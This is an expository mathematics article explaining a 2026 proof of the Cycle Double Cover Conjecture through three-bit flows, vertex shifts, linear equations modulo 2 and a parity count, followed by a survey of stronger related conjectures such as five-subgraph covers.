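In 1992 Genghua Fan used Seymour's 6-flow theorem to prove that every bridgeless graph has ten even subgraphs that together cover each edge exactly six times. By combining copies of the fourfold and sixfold covers, we can cover every edge exactly k times for any even k ≥ 4, so k = 2 was the only positive even case still open.

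We can't usually get a double cover by subtracting a fourfold cover from a sixfold one. This would work if the seven even subgraphs of the fourfold cover were among the ten of the sixfold cover, but the three left over would then cover every edge twice, forming a 3-CDC, which no snark has.

The fourfold cover of a snark cannot be halved to give a double cover. Giving each of the seven even subgraphs weight 1/2 would cover every edge with total weight 2, but a double cover must use each subgraph a whole number of times. No choice of whole numbers covers every edge exactly twice, whichever three-bit flow we start with.

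To prove this, we first show that every three-bit flow on a snark uses all seven labels. Suppose that some label x never occurs. Take the four of the seven even subgraphs that would contain an edge labelled x, and let y be any other nonzero label. By the rule for fourfold covers, edges labelled y lie in four of the seven, as do edges labelled x + y. Each of the seven contains the edges labelled x + y exactly when it contains those labelled x or those labelled y, but not both. If k of the seven contain both x and y, then 4 + 4 − 2k = 4, so k = 2. The four chosen subgraphs therefore cover every edge exactly twice, forming a 4-CDC, which a snark cannot have.

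Now suppose that all seven labels occur, and that we can cover every edge exactly twice by using each of the seven even subgraphs some number of times. Let N be the total number of uses, and let H be one of the seven, used h times. Four different labels occur on the edges of H. Choose one edge with each of these labels. The cover must contain these four edges eight times in total. Each use of H contains all four of them. Each use of any other even subgraph on the list contains exactly two, by the same kind of count as before. So

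4h + 2(N − h) = 8,

which gives h = 4 − N. Every even subgraph on the list must therefore occur the same number of times. Then N = 7h, and so h = 1/2.

Adding the seven even subgraphs to each other doesn't help, because every nonzero sum is already one of the seven. We could split them into individual cycles and choose among those, but the 8-flow theorem doesn't control how they split. A general method for constructing double covers had to find even subgraphs other than these seven.

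### Combining two flows

Using more than one flow can yield further even subgraphs. According to Kintali, Zhang related nowhere-zero 4-flows to double covers with a bounded number of cycles. A construction with six even subgraphs shows the connection. Suppose that two subgraphs H and K together contain every edge of G, that their common edges form an even subgraph W, and that H and K each have a two-bit flow. The flow on H gives three even subgraphs that cover each edge of H twice. If we add W modulo 2 to all three, they cover each edge of W once and every other edge of H twice. Doing the same in K gives three more. Each group of three covers every edge of W once, and every other edge of G is covered twice by one group, so the six subgraphs form a 6-CDC.

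For a cubic graph that is not 3-edge-colourable, the difficulty is finding H and K. Every 6-CDC gives such a pair. We divide its six even subgraphs into two groups of three, and let H contain the edges covered by the first group and K the edges covered by the second. Each edge in both H and K is covered once by each group, so these edges are the sum of the three even subgraphs in either group and therefore form an even subgraph. To give H a two-bit flow, we label the three subgraphs in the first group 01, 10 and 11, and assign each edge the sum of the labels of the subgraphs that contain it. The same works for K with the second group. So the condition on H and K is equivalent to having a 6-CDC.

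Xie and Zhang (2009), in *Flows, flow-pair covers and cycle double covers*, used pairs of integer flows on the same graph. Kintali describes their extra hypotheses as conditions on parity and on support, the set of edges where a flow is nonzero.

Two integer 4-flows f and g, which may be zero on some edges, show how such conditions can produce a double cover. Suppose that every edge has a nonzero value in at least one flow, and that wherever one flow has the value 2 or −2, the other is zero. We can construct a 5-CDC as follows:

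1. Let A be the set of edges where f is odd. This is an even subgraph, because the values of f modulo 2 form a one-bit flow.
2. Direct each cycle of A one way round, which gives a flow with values 1 and −1 on A. Add this flow to f and divide the result by 2. The new values are whole numbers, and they are odd wherever f was 2 or −2.
3. Let S be the set of edges where the new flow is odd. The even subgraphs S and S + A cover the edges with f = ±2 twice and the edges of A once.
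4. Do the same for g, which gives even subgraphs B, T and T + B.
5. Include A + B. If both f and g are odd on an edge, the edge already has its two occurrences. If only one is odd and the other is zero, A + B provides the second occurrence.

The five even subgraphs S, S + A, T, T + B and A + B therefore cover every edge exactly twice.

The converse also holds, so this condition is equivalent to having a 5-CDC. Given a 5-CDC with even subgraphs C₁ to C₅, direct the cycles of C₁ and of C₁ + C₂, and treat each as a flow with values 1 and −1. Twice the flow on C₁ plus the flow on C₁ + C₂ is a suitable f, and C₃ and C₄ give g in the same way. The 8-flow theorem guarantees a three-bit flow on every bridgeless graph, but not a pair of 4-flows that satisfies this condition.

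## The 2026 proof, first half: from a flow to pairs of labels

The 2026 proof needs only one three-bit flow, which the 8-flow theorem provides for every bridgeless graph. It uses the flow to give each edge a pair of labels, and the edges that share a label form an even subgraph. These subgraphs usually differ from the seven that come directly from the flow. Suitable pairs are easy to find at any one vertex, but it is hard to choose them so that each edge gets the same pair at both ends.

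### Two labels on every edge

OpenAI's first lemma is about cubic graphs without loops. Suppose we give every edge two different labels so that each label appears on either zero or two of the edges at every vertex. Then the graph has a cycle double cover.

To prove this, we collect the edges that carry a given label. Every vertex meets zero or two of them, so they form an even subgraph. Each edge carries two labels, so it lies in exactly two of these even subgraphs.

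Geelen calls such a labelling an "edge-bicolouring" and defines it for all graphs, with the condition that each label appears an even number of times at every vertex. We can also turn a cycle double cover into an edge-bicolouring by giving each cycle its own label and marking every edge with the labels of its two cycles, so a graph has one exactly when it has the other. The lemma therefore only restates the problem, but the restatement becomes useful when the labels are three-bit vectors, because we can add these to each other and to the values of a flow.

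There are eight three-bit vectors, so this method produces an 8-CDC. As Kintali notes, the number of cycles may differ from eight. The edges that share a given label may form several separate cycles, and some labels may not occur.

Oum states that every bridgeless graph has an 8-CDC. Undoing the reduction to cubic graphs never requires a ninth even subgraph, because each step only puts edges back into the existing eight.

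A proper 3-edge-colouring is the special case with three labels, where each label marks the cycles formed by two of the colours. A snark has no 4-CDC, so it needs at least five labels.

### From flow values to pairs

Any labelling of this kind by three-bit vectors gives a three-bit flow, whose value on each edge is the sum of the edge's two labels. This sum is nonzero because the two labels are different. The three sums at each vertex add up to 000 because every label there occurs twice. The proof goes in the opposite direction, using a flow f to look for a pair of labels on each edge e that add up to f(e).

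The simplest rule, which gives every edge e the pair {t, t + f(e)} for one fixed vector t, does not produce a cycle double cover. The two labels add up to f(e), and each edge gets the same pair at both ends. But if the edges at a vertex have flow values x, y and z, their pairs are {t, t + x}, {t, t + y} and {t, t + z}, so t appears three times and each of the other labels once. The edges labelled t make up the whole graph, which is not an even subgraph.

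The rule that works uses the flow values of the other two edges. At a vertex v, choose a vector tᵥ, called the vertex shift, and assign the pairs as follows:

| Flow value of the edge | Its pair of labels at v |
|---|---|
| x | {tᵥ + y, tᵥ + z} |
| y | {tᵥ + x, tᵥ + z} |
| z | {tᵥ + x, tᵥ + y} |

The labels in the first row add up to y + z, which equals x because x + y + z = 000, and the other rows work the same way. Only three labels occur at v, and each appears on two of the edges. This is true for all eight possible values of tᵥ.

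These are the only ways to choose the pairs at v. In any valid choice, three labels occur, and each is missing from one edge. The flow fixes the sum of the two labels on each edge, so the label missing from the first edge determines the other two. There are therefore eight choices, one for each value of tᵥ.

Oum introduced this symmetric rule to simplify the original proof, and Geelen's notes use the same pairs. OpenAI's version puts the three edges at each vertex in some order and gives them the pairs

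{t, t + x}, {t + x, t + z} and {t, t + z}.

The first and third pairs come from the simple rule that fails. The second is that rule's pair {t, t + y} with x added to both labels, so each of the labels t, t + x and t + z now appears twice. Kintali pictures these labels as the corners of a triangle whose sides are the three edges, so changing t moves all the corners at once.

The two versions are equivalent. If we set tᵥ = t + y, where y is the flow value of the second edge, the symmetric rule gives exactly OpenAI's pairs. The symmetric form has the advantage of not singling out an edge at every vertex.

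### Making the two ends agree

Each edge now has a pair of labels at each end, and the two pairs may be different. Let e be an edge between u and v. Choose one of the other two edges at u and call it a, and choose one of the other two edges at v and call it b. The remaining edge at u has the value f(a) + f(e), and the remaining edge at v has the value f(b) + f(e). The pairs for e are therefore:

- at u: {tᵤ + f(a), tᵤ + f(a) + f(e)}
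- at v: {tᵥ + f(b), tᵥ + f(b) + f(e)}

The labels within each pair differ by f(e). The two pairs are therefore the same exactly when their first labels are either equal or differ by f(e). In other words, the sum

tᵤ + f(a) + tᵥ + f(b)

must be either 000 or f(e). Let εₑ be a bit that is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and let dₑ = f(a) + f(b), which we know from the flow. Since adding and subtracting are the same modulo 2, we can write the condition as

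tᵤ + tᵥ + εₑ f(e) = dₑ.

If we can find shifts and bits that satisfy this equation for every edge, then each edge has a single pair of labels, and the lemma gives a cycle double cover.

It doesn't matter which edges we call a and b, because choosing the other edge at u changes dₑ by f(e), and switching εₑ cancels that change. Oum leaves out εₑ and requires tᵤ + tᵥ to be either dₑ or dₑ + f(e).

The bit makes the problem linear. The two labels on an edge have no order, so its ends can agree in two ways, and many such either-or conditions can be very hard to satisfy together. But the two possibilities differ by a known vector, so one unknown bit covers both. Each vector equation then becomes three equations modulo 2, one for each coordinate.

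If a graph has a proper 3-edge-colouring, we can use the colours as flow values and set all the shifts to zero. Every vertex then has the same three flow values, so both ends of a red edge give it the same pair, the values for blue and green. Zero shifts can't work for every edge of a snark. With zero shifts, the two ends of an edge give it the same pair only if they have the same three flow values. If that were true of every edge in a connected graph, the whole flow would use only three values and would be a proper 3-edge-colouring, which a snark doesn't have.

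### The equations on K4

Here is a three-bit flow on K4, chosen to give simple labels. The middle columns list the pairs that the symmetric rule gives at each end when all the shifts are 000:

| Edge | Flow value | Pair at the lower-numbered end | Pair at the higher-numbered end | Pair at both ends after shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 110 | {101, 011} | {100, 010} | {100, 010} |
| 13 | 101 | {110, 011} | {100, 001} | {100, 001} |
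| 14 | 011 | {110, 101} | {010, 001} | {010, 001} |
| 23 | 100 | {110, 010} | {101, 001} | {000, 100} |
| 24 | 010 | {110, 100} | {011, 001} | {000, 010} |
| 34 | 001 | {101, 100} | {011, 010} | {000, 001} |

Without shifts, each of the six edges gets different pairs at its two ends. For example, edge 12 gets {101, 011} at vertex 1, from edges 13 and 14, but {100, 010} at vertex 2, from edges 23 and 24.

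To write down the equations, draw K4 with the corners 1, 2 and 3 in clockwise order and vertex 4 in the middle. At each end of an edge, let a or b be the next edge clockwise. For edge 12 these are 14 and 23, so d₁₂ = 011 + 100 = 111. The other five edges also give 111. The equation for edge 12 is

t₁ + t₂ + ε₁₂ · 110 = 111.

The first bits of t₁ and t₂ must add up to 1 together with ε₁₂, and so must the second bits together with ε₁₂. The third bits must add up to 1 without ε₁₂.

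Suppose we set every εₑ to 1 and start with t₁ = 111. The equations for the three edges at vertex 1 then give t₂ = 110, t₃ = 101 and t₄ = 011. The other three edges provide a check:

- Edge 23: t₂ + t₃ = 011, which equals 111 + 100.
- Edge 24: t₂ + t₄ = 101, which equals 111 + 010.
- Edge 34: t₃ + t₄ = 110, which equals 111 + 001.

All the equations hold, and the last column of the table shows the resulting pairs. The edges labelled 100 form the triangle 1-2-3, those labelled 010 form 1-2-4, those labelled 001 form 1-3-4, and those labelled 000 form 2-3-4. This is the cover by four triangles, and the other four labels are unused.

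Choosing the wrong bit for one edge can force the two ends of another edge to have different pairs. If we keep t₁ = 111 but set ε₁₂ to 0, then t₂ = 000. Edge 12 still has the pair {100, 010} at both ends. For edge 13 to have the same pair at both ends, t₃ must be 000 or 101, which gives edge 23 the pair {101, 001} or {000, 100} at vertex 3. But edge 23 has the pair {110, 010} at vertex 2, so its ends differ in either case. We therefore have to solve the equations for all the edges together.

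### Reading the bits as twists

Hušek and Šámal derive the same equations from drawings on surfaces. The three edges at a vertex v separate three corners, each lying between two of the edges. We can name each corner tᵥ + f(g), where g is the third edge. The names of the corners on the two sides of an edge are then its pair of labels at v.

As we follow an edge e from u to v, each of the two corners at u continues into one of the two corners at v. There are two ways to match them up, and εₑ records which one we use. To make this precise, Hušek and Šámal fix a cyclic order of the edges at every vertex and let a and b be the edges that follow e in the orders at u and v. If both orders are clockwise in a flat drawing, the bit has this meaning:

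- If εₑ = 1, each face stays on its own side of the edge.
- If εₑ = 0, the edge has a twist, and the two faces cross over halfway along it.

Any choice of bits gives an embedding of the graph in some surface, but the embedding may have singular edges. A solution of the equations prevents this, because each face has the same name all the way round, and the names on the two sides of an edge e differ by f(e), which is never 000. Since the graph is cubic, the result is a strong embedding.

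In the K4 example, every bit is 1, so there are no twists and the four triangles are the faces on a sphere. If we instead use the flow from the 3-edge-colouring of K4, with all shifts set to zero and the same clockwise orders, every dₑ is 000 and every bit is 0. All six edges then have a twist, and the faces are the three 4-cycles on the projective plane.

The vectors dₑ can be made zero for any cubic graph with a proper 3-edge-colouring. If the cyclic order at every vertex is red, blue, green, then a and b always have the same colour, so their flow values cancel. Setting all the shifts and bits to zero then solves the equations. Hušek and Šámal consider the nonzero right-hand side the "key novelty" of OpenAI's approach.

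We can also recover the flow and the shifts from a cover. Suppose a cubic graph has an 8-CDC whose even subgraphs are named by the eight three-bit vectors. The flow value of an edge is the sum of the names of the two subgraphs that contain it. The three subgraphs that pass through a vertex v are named tᵥ + x, tᵥ + y and tᵥ + z. These names add up to tᵥ because x, y and z cancel. At vertex 1 of K4, for example, the names are 100, 010 and 001, and their sum is 111, the shift we found. So every named 8-CDC of a cubic graph comes from exactly one flow and one solution of its equations.

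### As many equations as unknowns

A cubic graph with n vertices has 3n/2 edges. The shifts contain 3n unknown bits, and the edges add another 3n/2. Each edge gives three equations, so there are 9n/2 equations in 9n/2 unknowns. For K4 there are 18 of each.

The equations are never independent. If they were, they would have exactly one solution for any vectors dₑ, but adding the same vector to every shift leaves tᵤ + tᵥ unchanged on every edge, so any solution gives seven others. These contain the same even subgraphs under different names. Because the equations are dependent, their left-hand sides must satisfy some relation, and there is no solution if the vectors dₑ violate it.

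The system for the K4 flow in the table has exactly eight solutions. The only other double cover of K4, the three 4-cycles, would produce a flow with three different values, whereas this flow has six. Because there are eight solutions, only one in eight of the possible right-hand sides makes the system solvable. The right-hand side that comes from the flow does, and the second half of the proof shows that the same is true for every three-bit flow on a loopless cubic graph.

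## The 2026 proof, second half: why the equations always have a solution

The agreement equations are not independent, so they might contradict each other. If they did, no choice of vertex shifts would give every edge the same pair of labels at both ends. The second lemma in OpenAI's proof states that the equations never contradict each other for a three-bit flow on a loopless cubic graph. The lemma's proof takes about a page and uses only linear algebra modulo 2 and a count of edges.

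### How a system modulo 2 can fail

The equations p + q = 0 and p + q = 1 have no common solution, because adding them modulo 2 gives 0 = 1. In every unsolvable system of linear equations modulo 2, some of the equations add up to 0 = 1.

Kintali proves this by elimination. We choose an unknown and an equation that contains it, then add that equation to every other equation containing the unknown, so that the unknown remains in only one equation. We repeat this with a new equation and a new unknown for as long as we can. Every resulting equation is a sum of original ones. If one of these sums is 0 = 1, we have found the contradiction. Otherwise, each equation either is 0 = 0 or contains a chosen unknown that appears in no other equation. We can then set all the other unknowns to 0 and read off the values of the chosen ones.

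It is therefore enough to prove that no selection of agreement equations adds up to 0 = 1. OpenAI states this criterion in terms of dual vector spaces, and Oum derives it from a standard theorem about matrices.

### What a contradiction would look like

Each edge e gives three equations, one for each bit. Let hₑ be the three-bit vector that marks the equations we select, so 101 means the first and third. Adding the selected bits of a vector s gives the dot product hₑ·s, which we compute by multiplying the two vectors bit by bit and adding the results modulo 2. For example, 101·110 = 1. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is 0. Modulo 2, a nonzero vector can be orthogonal to itself, since 110·110 = 0.

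For an edge e between u and v, the selected equations add up to

hₑ·tᵤ + hₑ·tᵥ + εₑ(hₑ·f(e)) = hₑ·dₑ.

When we add these up over all the edges, every unknown has to cancel:

- The bit εₑ appears only in the equations for e, so it cancels only if hₑ·f(e) = 0.
- The shift tᵥ appears once for each of the three edges at v. Its total is the dot product of tᵥ with the sum of the three vectors hₑ, so it cancels only if those vectors add up to 000.

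The vectors hₑ therefore form a flow, possibly with some values equal to 000, and each hₑ is orthogonal to the value of f on the same edge. Hušek and Šámal call h an "annihilator flow" of f. The equations contradict each other if the right-hand sides hₑ·dₑ add up to 1 for some h, so the proof has to show that they add up to 0 for every h.

The K4 flow from the first half of the proof has an annihilator flow that selects six equations. In this table, pᵥ and qᵥ are the first two bits of tᵥ, and every dₑ is 111 as before:

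| Edge | f | h | Selected equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 110 | 110 | p₁ + p₂ + ε₁₂ = 1 and q₁ + q₂ + ε₁₂ = 1 |
| 13 | 101 | 010 | q₁ + q₃ = 1 |
| 14 | 011 | 100 | p₁ + p₄ = 1 |
| 23 | 100 | 010 | q₂ + q₃ = 1 |
| 24 | 010 | 100 | p₂ + p₄ = 1 |
| 34 | 001 | 000 | none |

When the equations are added, the left-hand sides cancel because every unknown appears twice. The six 1s on the right also cancel, which leaves 0 = 0. If d₁₂ had been 011 instead of 111, the first equation would have ended in 0, the sum would have been 0 = 1, and the system would have had no solution.

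We get this h from f by exchanging the first two bits of each value and replacing the third with 0. The same rule gives an annihilator flow for any three-bit flow. If f(e) has bits f₁, f₂ and f₃, then hₑ·f(e) = f₂f₁ + f₁f₂ = 0, and the vectors hₑ add up to 000 at each vertex because the values of f do. We can do the same with the other two pairs of bits and add the results in every combination, which gives seven nonzero annihilator flows in all. Every three-bit flow on a cubic graph therefore has at least seven nonzero annihilator flows, each of which might give a contradiction. The K4 flow has exactly these seven, but other flows can have more, so the proof needs an argument that works for all of them.

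### The contribution of a vertex

The vector dₑ is the sum of two flow values, f(a) from an edge at u and f(b) from an edge at v. We can therefore split hₑ·dₑ into hₑ·f(a), which we count at u, and hₑ·f(b), which we count at v. The contribution of each vertex is then the sum of three terms, one for each of its edges.

Let x, y and z be the flow values at a vertex, and let hₓ, h_y and h_z be the values of h on the same three edges. Each term is the dot product of one of these vectors with the flow value of a different edge. There are six such products, and they are all equal:

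hₓ·y = hₓ·z = h_y·z = h_y·x = h_z·x = h_z·y.

For the first equality, hₓ·y + hₓ·z = hₓ·(y + z) = hₓ·x = 0. For the second, hₓ·z + h_y·z = (hₓ + h_y)·z = h_z·z = 0. The remaining steps alternate between these two arguments. The three terms at the vertex are therefore equal, and since three equal bits add up to that bit, the contribution is their common value. It doesn't depend on which edges we called a and b.

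The contribution is 1 exactly when hₓ, h_y and h_z are all nonzero. If it is 1, each of these three vectors has a dot product of 1 with some vector, so none of them is 000. If it is 0, each is orthogonal to x, y and z. Only one nonzero three-bit vector, w, is orthogonal to all three flow values. This is because x and y are independent, so requiring orthogonality to each halves the number of candidates, from eight to four and then to two, one of which is 000. So hₓ, h_y and h_z are each either 000 or w. They add up to 000, so w occurs twice or not at all, and at least one of the three vectors is 000.

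### An even number of vertices

If we delete every edge on which h is 000, each vertex keeps zero, two or three edges. It cannot keep exactly one, because the values of h at each vertex sum to 000 and a single nonzero vector cannot. The vertices that keep three edges are the ones that contribute 1.

By the handshake lemma, every graph has an even number of vertices of odd degree, because the degrees add up to twice the number of edges. An even number of vertices therefore contribute 1, so the right-hand sides add up to 0. No selection of equations gives 0 = 1, so the system has a solution and the graph has a cycle double cover.

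In the K4 example, the values of h at each of vertices 1 and 2 are 110, 010 and 100. These are all nonzero, and each vertex contributes 1. For instance, 110·101 = 1 at vertex 1. The values are 010, 010 and 000 at vertex 3, and 100, 100 and 000 at vertex 4, so both vertices contribute 0. The total is 1 + 1 = 0, which agrees with the six equations.

Geelen finishes the proof with a cut instead of the handshake lemma. The product hₑ·dₑ is 1 exactly when one end of e contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. In K4 these edges are 13, 14, 23 and 24, which separate vertices 1 and 2 from vertices 3 and 4. In general, let X be the set of vertices that contribute 0. Each vertex in X has an even number of edges with nonzero h. Adding these numbers over X counts the edges inside X twice, so an even number of edges with nonzero h lead out of X. Every edge that leads out of X ends at a vertex where all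 three vectors are nonzero, so it has nonzero h. The number of edges leading out of X is therefore even, and each has hₑ·dₑ = 1, so the total is again 0.

### Which assumptions the argument uses

The proof needs the graph to have no bridges only to guarantee that a nowhere-zero three-bit flow exists. Kintali notes that the rest of the proof uses neither this condition nor connectedness. It also does not use the properties that earlier attempts measured, such as girth, oddness and the number of edges needed to separate two cycles.

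The proof needs every flow value to be nonzero for two reasons. First, the two labels on an edge differ by its flow value, so an edge with the value 000 would get the same label twice. Second, a zero value on one edge would give the other two edges at the vertex equal values, so three nonzero vectors, instead of one, would be orthogonal to all the flow values at that vertex.

The final count requires each edge to have two different ends, so it excludes loops. The graphs here have none, because they are bridgeless and a loop at a vertex of degree 3 leaves room for only one other edge, which would be a bridge.

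### Two, three and four bits

We can write down the same equations for a flow whose labels have k bits. The shifts then contain kn unknown bits and the edges another 3n/2, while the edges give 3kn/2 equations:

| Bits | Unknowns | Equations | Nonzero vectors orthogonal to all flow values at a vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7n/2 | 3n | 0 |
| 3 | 9n/2 | 9n/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 11n/2 | 6n | 3 |
| 5 | 13n/2 | 15n/2 | 7 |

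With two bits, the flow is a proper 3-edge-colouring, so the equations always have a solution, as we saw in the first half. The parity argument also shows this, and is very short in this case. The only nonzero vector orthogonal to a given nonzero two-bit vector is the one with its bits exchanged. On a connected graph, the only nonzero annihilator flow is therefore f with its two bits exchanged on every edge. Each of the n vertices contributes 1, so the total is n, which is even because the graph is cubic.

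The argument fails with four bits because a vertex that keeps three edges can contribute 0. Suppose the flow values at a vertex are 1000, 0100 and 1100. Then h can be 0010, 0001 and 0011 on the three edges. These vectors are all nonzero and add up to 0000, but they are orthogonal to every flow value, so the vertex contributes 0. The handshake lemma therefore doesn't determine how many of the vertices that keep three edges contribute 1.

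The equations can then really be unsolvable, as Hušek and Šámal show with a construction that we can carry out on the complete bipartite graph K₃,₃. This graph joins each of the vertices A, B and C to each of 1, 2 and 3. The first two bits of the flow come from a proper 3-edge-colouring, the third marks the cycle A-2-B-3, and the fourth marks the cycle A-1-B-2. Each cell gives the flow value of an edge, with h in brackets:

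| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0101 (0010) | 1011 (0011) | 1110 (0001) |
| B | 1001 (0000) | 1111 (0000) | 0110 (0000) |
| C | 1100 (0010) | 0100 (0011) | 1000 (0001) |

In every row and column, the flow values and the values of h each add up to 0000. The two vectors in each cell are orthogonal. Vertices 1, 2, 3 and B each have an edge where h is 0000, so they contribute 0. At C, the flow values have no 1s in the last two places and h has none in the first two, so C also contributes 0. A contributes 0010·1011 = 1, so the total is 1. The selected equations therefore add up to 0 = 1, and there is no solution.

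K₃,₃ still has a cycle double cover, which we can find by using only the first two bits, but the four-bit flow doesn't lead to one. The example is also a useful check on the proof, because an argument that worked for any number of bits would prove something false.

For planar cubic graphs, the equations have a solution for any number of bits k. Every nowhere-zero flow on a plane graph comes from a colouring of its faces, so we can label the faces with k-bit vectors such that the labels on the two sides of each edge differ and add up to the edge's flow value. Three different faces meet at each vertex, and each face borders two of the vertex's edges, so the face labels form a valid labelling of the edges.

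Every nonplanar cubic graph, however, has a flow for which the equations fail. By Kuratowski's theorem, a nonplanar graph contains a subdivision of K₃,₃ or of K₅, the complete graph on five vertices. The vertices of K₅ have degree 4, so a cubic graph can't contain a subdivision of it and must contain one of K₃,₃. Hušek and Šámal take any nowhere-zero flow on the whole graph and add two bits that mark two cycles of the K₃,₃ subdivision, as in the example. The starting flow has two bits if the graph has a proper 3-edge-colouring and three if it is a snark, so the final flow has four or five bits respectively.

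This gives a new characterisation of planarity. A connected bridgeless cubic graph is planar exactly when the equations have a solution for every nowhere-zero five-bit flow. If the graph has a proper 3-edge-colouring, checking four-bit flows is enough. Experiments by Hušek and Šámal suggest that four bits are also enough for snarks, but they have no proof.

Three bits is therefore the shortest length for which every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero flow, and the longest for which the equations have a solution for every such flow on every cubic graph. If snarks had needed four bits, this argument would not have proved the conjecture. Some longer flows still lead to covers. Hušek and Šámal show that, for a cubic graph with n vertices and no parallel edges, every cycle double cover comes from some flow with about log₂ n bits. Each cycle in a cover has at least three edges, and the lengths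 of the cycles add up to 3n, so there are at most n cycles, and about log₂ n bits are enough to give each cycle its own label.

### Computing a cover

The proof argues by contradiction, but it also gives a practical way to find a cover. For a bridgeless graph without loops, we can proceed as follows:

1. Make the graph cubic. Kintali replaces each vertex of degree d with a cycle on d vertices and attaches one of the original edges to each of them. (If d = 2, the cycle consists of two parallel edges.) The new graph is bridgeless, and if the original has m edges, the new one has 2m vertices.
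2. Construct a three-bit flow from three spanning trees, as in the proof of the 8-flow theorem. Known algorithms find such trees efficiently.
3. Write down the agreement equations and solve them by elimination. The parity argument guarantees that 0 = 1 never appears.
4. For each of the eight labels, collect the edges that carry it and separate them into cycles.
5. Shrink the added cycles back to single vertices. Discard any cycle of the cover that used only added edges. Some of the others may now pass through a vertex more than once, and we split these into cycles there.

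Oum's version of the equations removes the bits εₑ, which makes step 3 smaller. For each edge, we take the dot product of its equation with two independent vectors orthogonal to f(e). In the K4 example, edge 12 has the flow value 110, so we can use 001 and 110. With 001, we find that the third bits of t₁ and t₂ add up to 1, and with 110, that p₁ + q₁ + p₂ + q₂ = 0. A cubic graph with n vertices then gives 3n equations in 3n unknowns, or 12 of each for K4 instead of 18. Ordinary elimination solves them in a number of steps that grows at most as n³.

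### How mathematicians checked the proof

OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof together with the text. Carmesin lists two more, both in Lean 4. Krystal Guo formalised the core argument, and Vaibhav Bajpai, Utku Okur and Carmesin independently wrote another version. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which is fairly easy here because the statement involves only graphs, bridges and cycles.

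Several mathematicians also rewrote the argument by hand. Oum gave a seminar talk on a slightly modified proof on 16 July, six days after the announcement, and aimed to make most of it accessible to undergraduates. His written exposition, dated 4 August, also proves the reduction to cubic graphs and the one case of the 8-flow theorem that the argument needs, for graphs that stay connected when any two edges are removed. He assumes only Fleischner's splitting lemma and the theorem of Tutte and Nash-Williams on disjoint spanning trees. Geelen wrote his notes, dated 20 July, "to clarify, to myself" how the proof works. He assumes the reduction and the three-bit flow, and goes through the linear algebra in about two pages.

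Kintali's paper dates from the same week as OpenAI's announcement and presents its argument as a different proof, developed with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The differences are in presentation. The paper starts from Seymour's 6-flow theorem and replaces dual spaces with explicit sums of equations. It uses the same equations and the same parity count at each vertex, in nearly the same notation, so it is better evidence that the argument can be written in elementary terms than that someone else found it independently.

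## Stronger conjectures, settled and open

A statement stronger than the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture could have been easier to prove, because an induction may assume the stronger statement for every smaller graph. The strong cycle double cover conjecture, that every cycle of a bridgeless graph belongs to some cycle double cover, illustrates the advantage mathematicians hoped for. After an edge is deleted from a cubic graph, it is easy to restore if one cycle in the smaller graph's cover contains both of the edges it has to join, but an ordinary cover may have no such cycle. Any two edges of a connected bridgeless cubic graph lie on a common cycle, and the strong conjecture would provide a cover that includes that cycle. But the induction must then prove the strong conjecture for the larger graph too, by finding, for each of its cycles, a cover that includes that cycle.

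The 2026 theorem leaves most of the stronger conjectures open, and later AI work has done little to change this. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 37 entries in combinatorics, but none of their titles names a conjecture discussed below.

### Five even subgraphs

Myriam Preissmann in 1981 and Uldis Celmins in 1984 independently conjectured that every bridgeless graph has a 5-CDC, a double cover by five even subgraphs. This would imply the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. Four even subgraphs are not enough for the Petersen graph, and the 2026 proof gives a cover by eight. Zhou and Wang's *Covering Bridgeless Claw-Free Cubic Graphs with Perfect Matchings* still treated the 5-CDC conjecture as open in October 2026.

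Hušek and Šámal restated the existence of a 5-CDC in a cubic graph as a condition on three-bit flows. Given such a flow, let F be the set of edges whose first bit is 1, and let M be the set of edges labelled 100. The graph has a 5-CDC exactly when it has a three-bit flow for which every connected piece left after deleting the edges of F contains an even number of ends of edges in M.

They derived this from the agreement equations by allowing only the labels 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100. We can also check it directly. Suppose first that the graph has a 5-CDC. Give its even subgraphs these five labels, and give each edge the sum of its two labels as its value. Then F is the subgraph labelled 100. Let A be the subgraph labelled 000. An edge has the value 100 only if it lies in both F and A, so M consists of the edges they share. No two edges of M meet, because the third edge at that vertex would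 have the value 000, which is impossible. So if we remove M from A, the remaining edges meet each end of M an odd number of times and every other vertex an even number of times. These edges all lie outside F, so by the handshake lemma each piece contains an even number of ends of M.

Conversely, suppose a flow satisfies the condition:

1. Pair up the ends of M within each piece, join each pair by a path in that piece, and add the paths modulo 2. Call the result P.
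2. Let A consist of M and P together. This is an even subgraph.
3. Let S and T be the sets of edges whose second and third bits are 1.
4. Take the five even subgraphs A, F, A + F + S, A + F + T and A + F + S + T.

An edge in M lies only in A and F. Any other edge of F lies in F and exactly one of the last three. An edge of P lies in A and exactly one of the last three. Every remaining edge lies in two of the last three. The result is a 5-CDC that includes F.

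The Petersen graph has some flows that satisfy the condition and others that don't. For the flow given earlier, F consists of the two pentagons, and the remaining pieces are the five spokes. The edges labelled 100 are 01, 23, 68 and 79. Vertex 0 is an end of one of these edges but vertex 5 is not, so the spoke 05 contains an odd number of ends and the condition fails. It had to fail because no cycle double cover contains both pentagons. The 5-CDC listed earlier gives a flow that works if the 9-cycle E has the name 100 and A, B, C and D have the names 000, 001, 010 and 011. Only the edges 12 and 57 then have the value 100. Deleting the edges of E leaves the three edges at vertex 0, which form one piece, and the separate edges 27, 38 and 69. The first piece contains the ends 1 and 5, the edge 27 contains the ends 2 and 7, and the other two pieces contain none, so the condition holds.

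The agreement equations for an 8-CDC have a solution for every three-bit flow. For a 5-CDC we have to choose the flow well, and the 8-flow theorem gives no control over that choice.

### Four perfect matchings

Another equivalent form of the 5-CDC conjecture uses perfect matchings, which are sets of edges that meet every vertex exactly once. A cubic graph is claw-free if, at every vertex, at least two of the three neighbours are adjacent. Hakobyan and Mkrtchyan proved in 2019 that the conjecture holds exactly when every bridgeless claw-free cubic graph has four perfect matchings that together cover all its edges.

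One direction has a short proof. Suppose that four perfect matchings together contain every edge of a cubic graph. Each matching contains one edge at every vertex, so at each vertex one edge belongs to two of the matchings and the other two edges belong to one each. The edges that belong to two matchings form a perfect matching D. Adding D modulo 2 to each of the four matchings gives four even subgraphs that together cover each edge of D twice and every other edge once. The edges outside D form a fifth even subgraph, which completes a 5-CDC.

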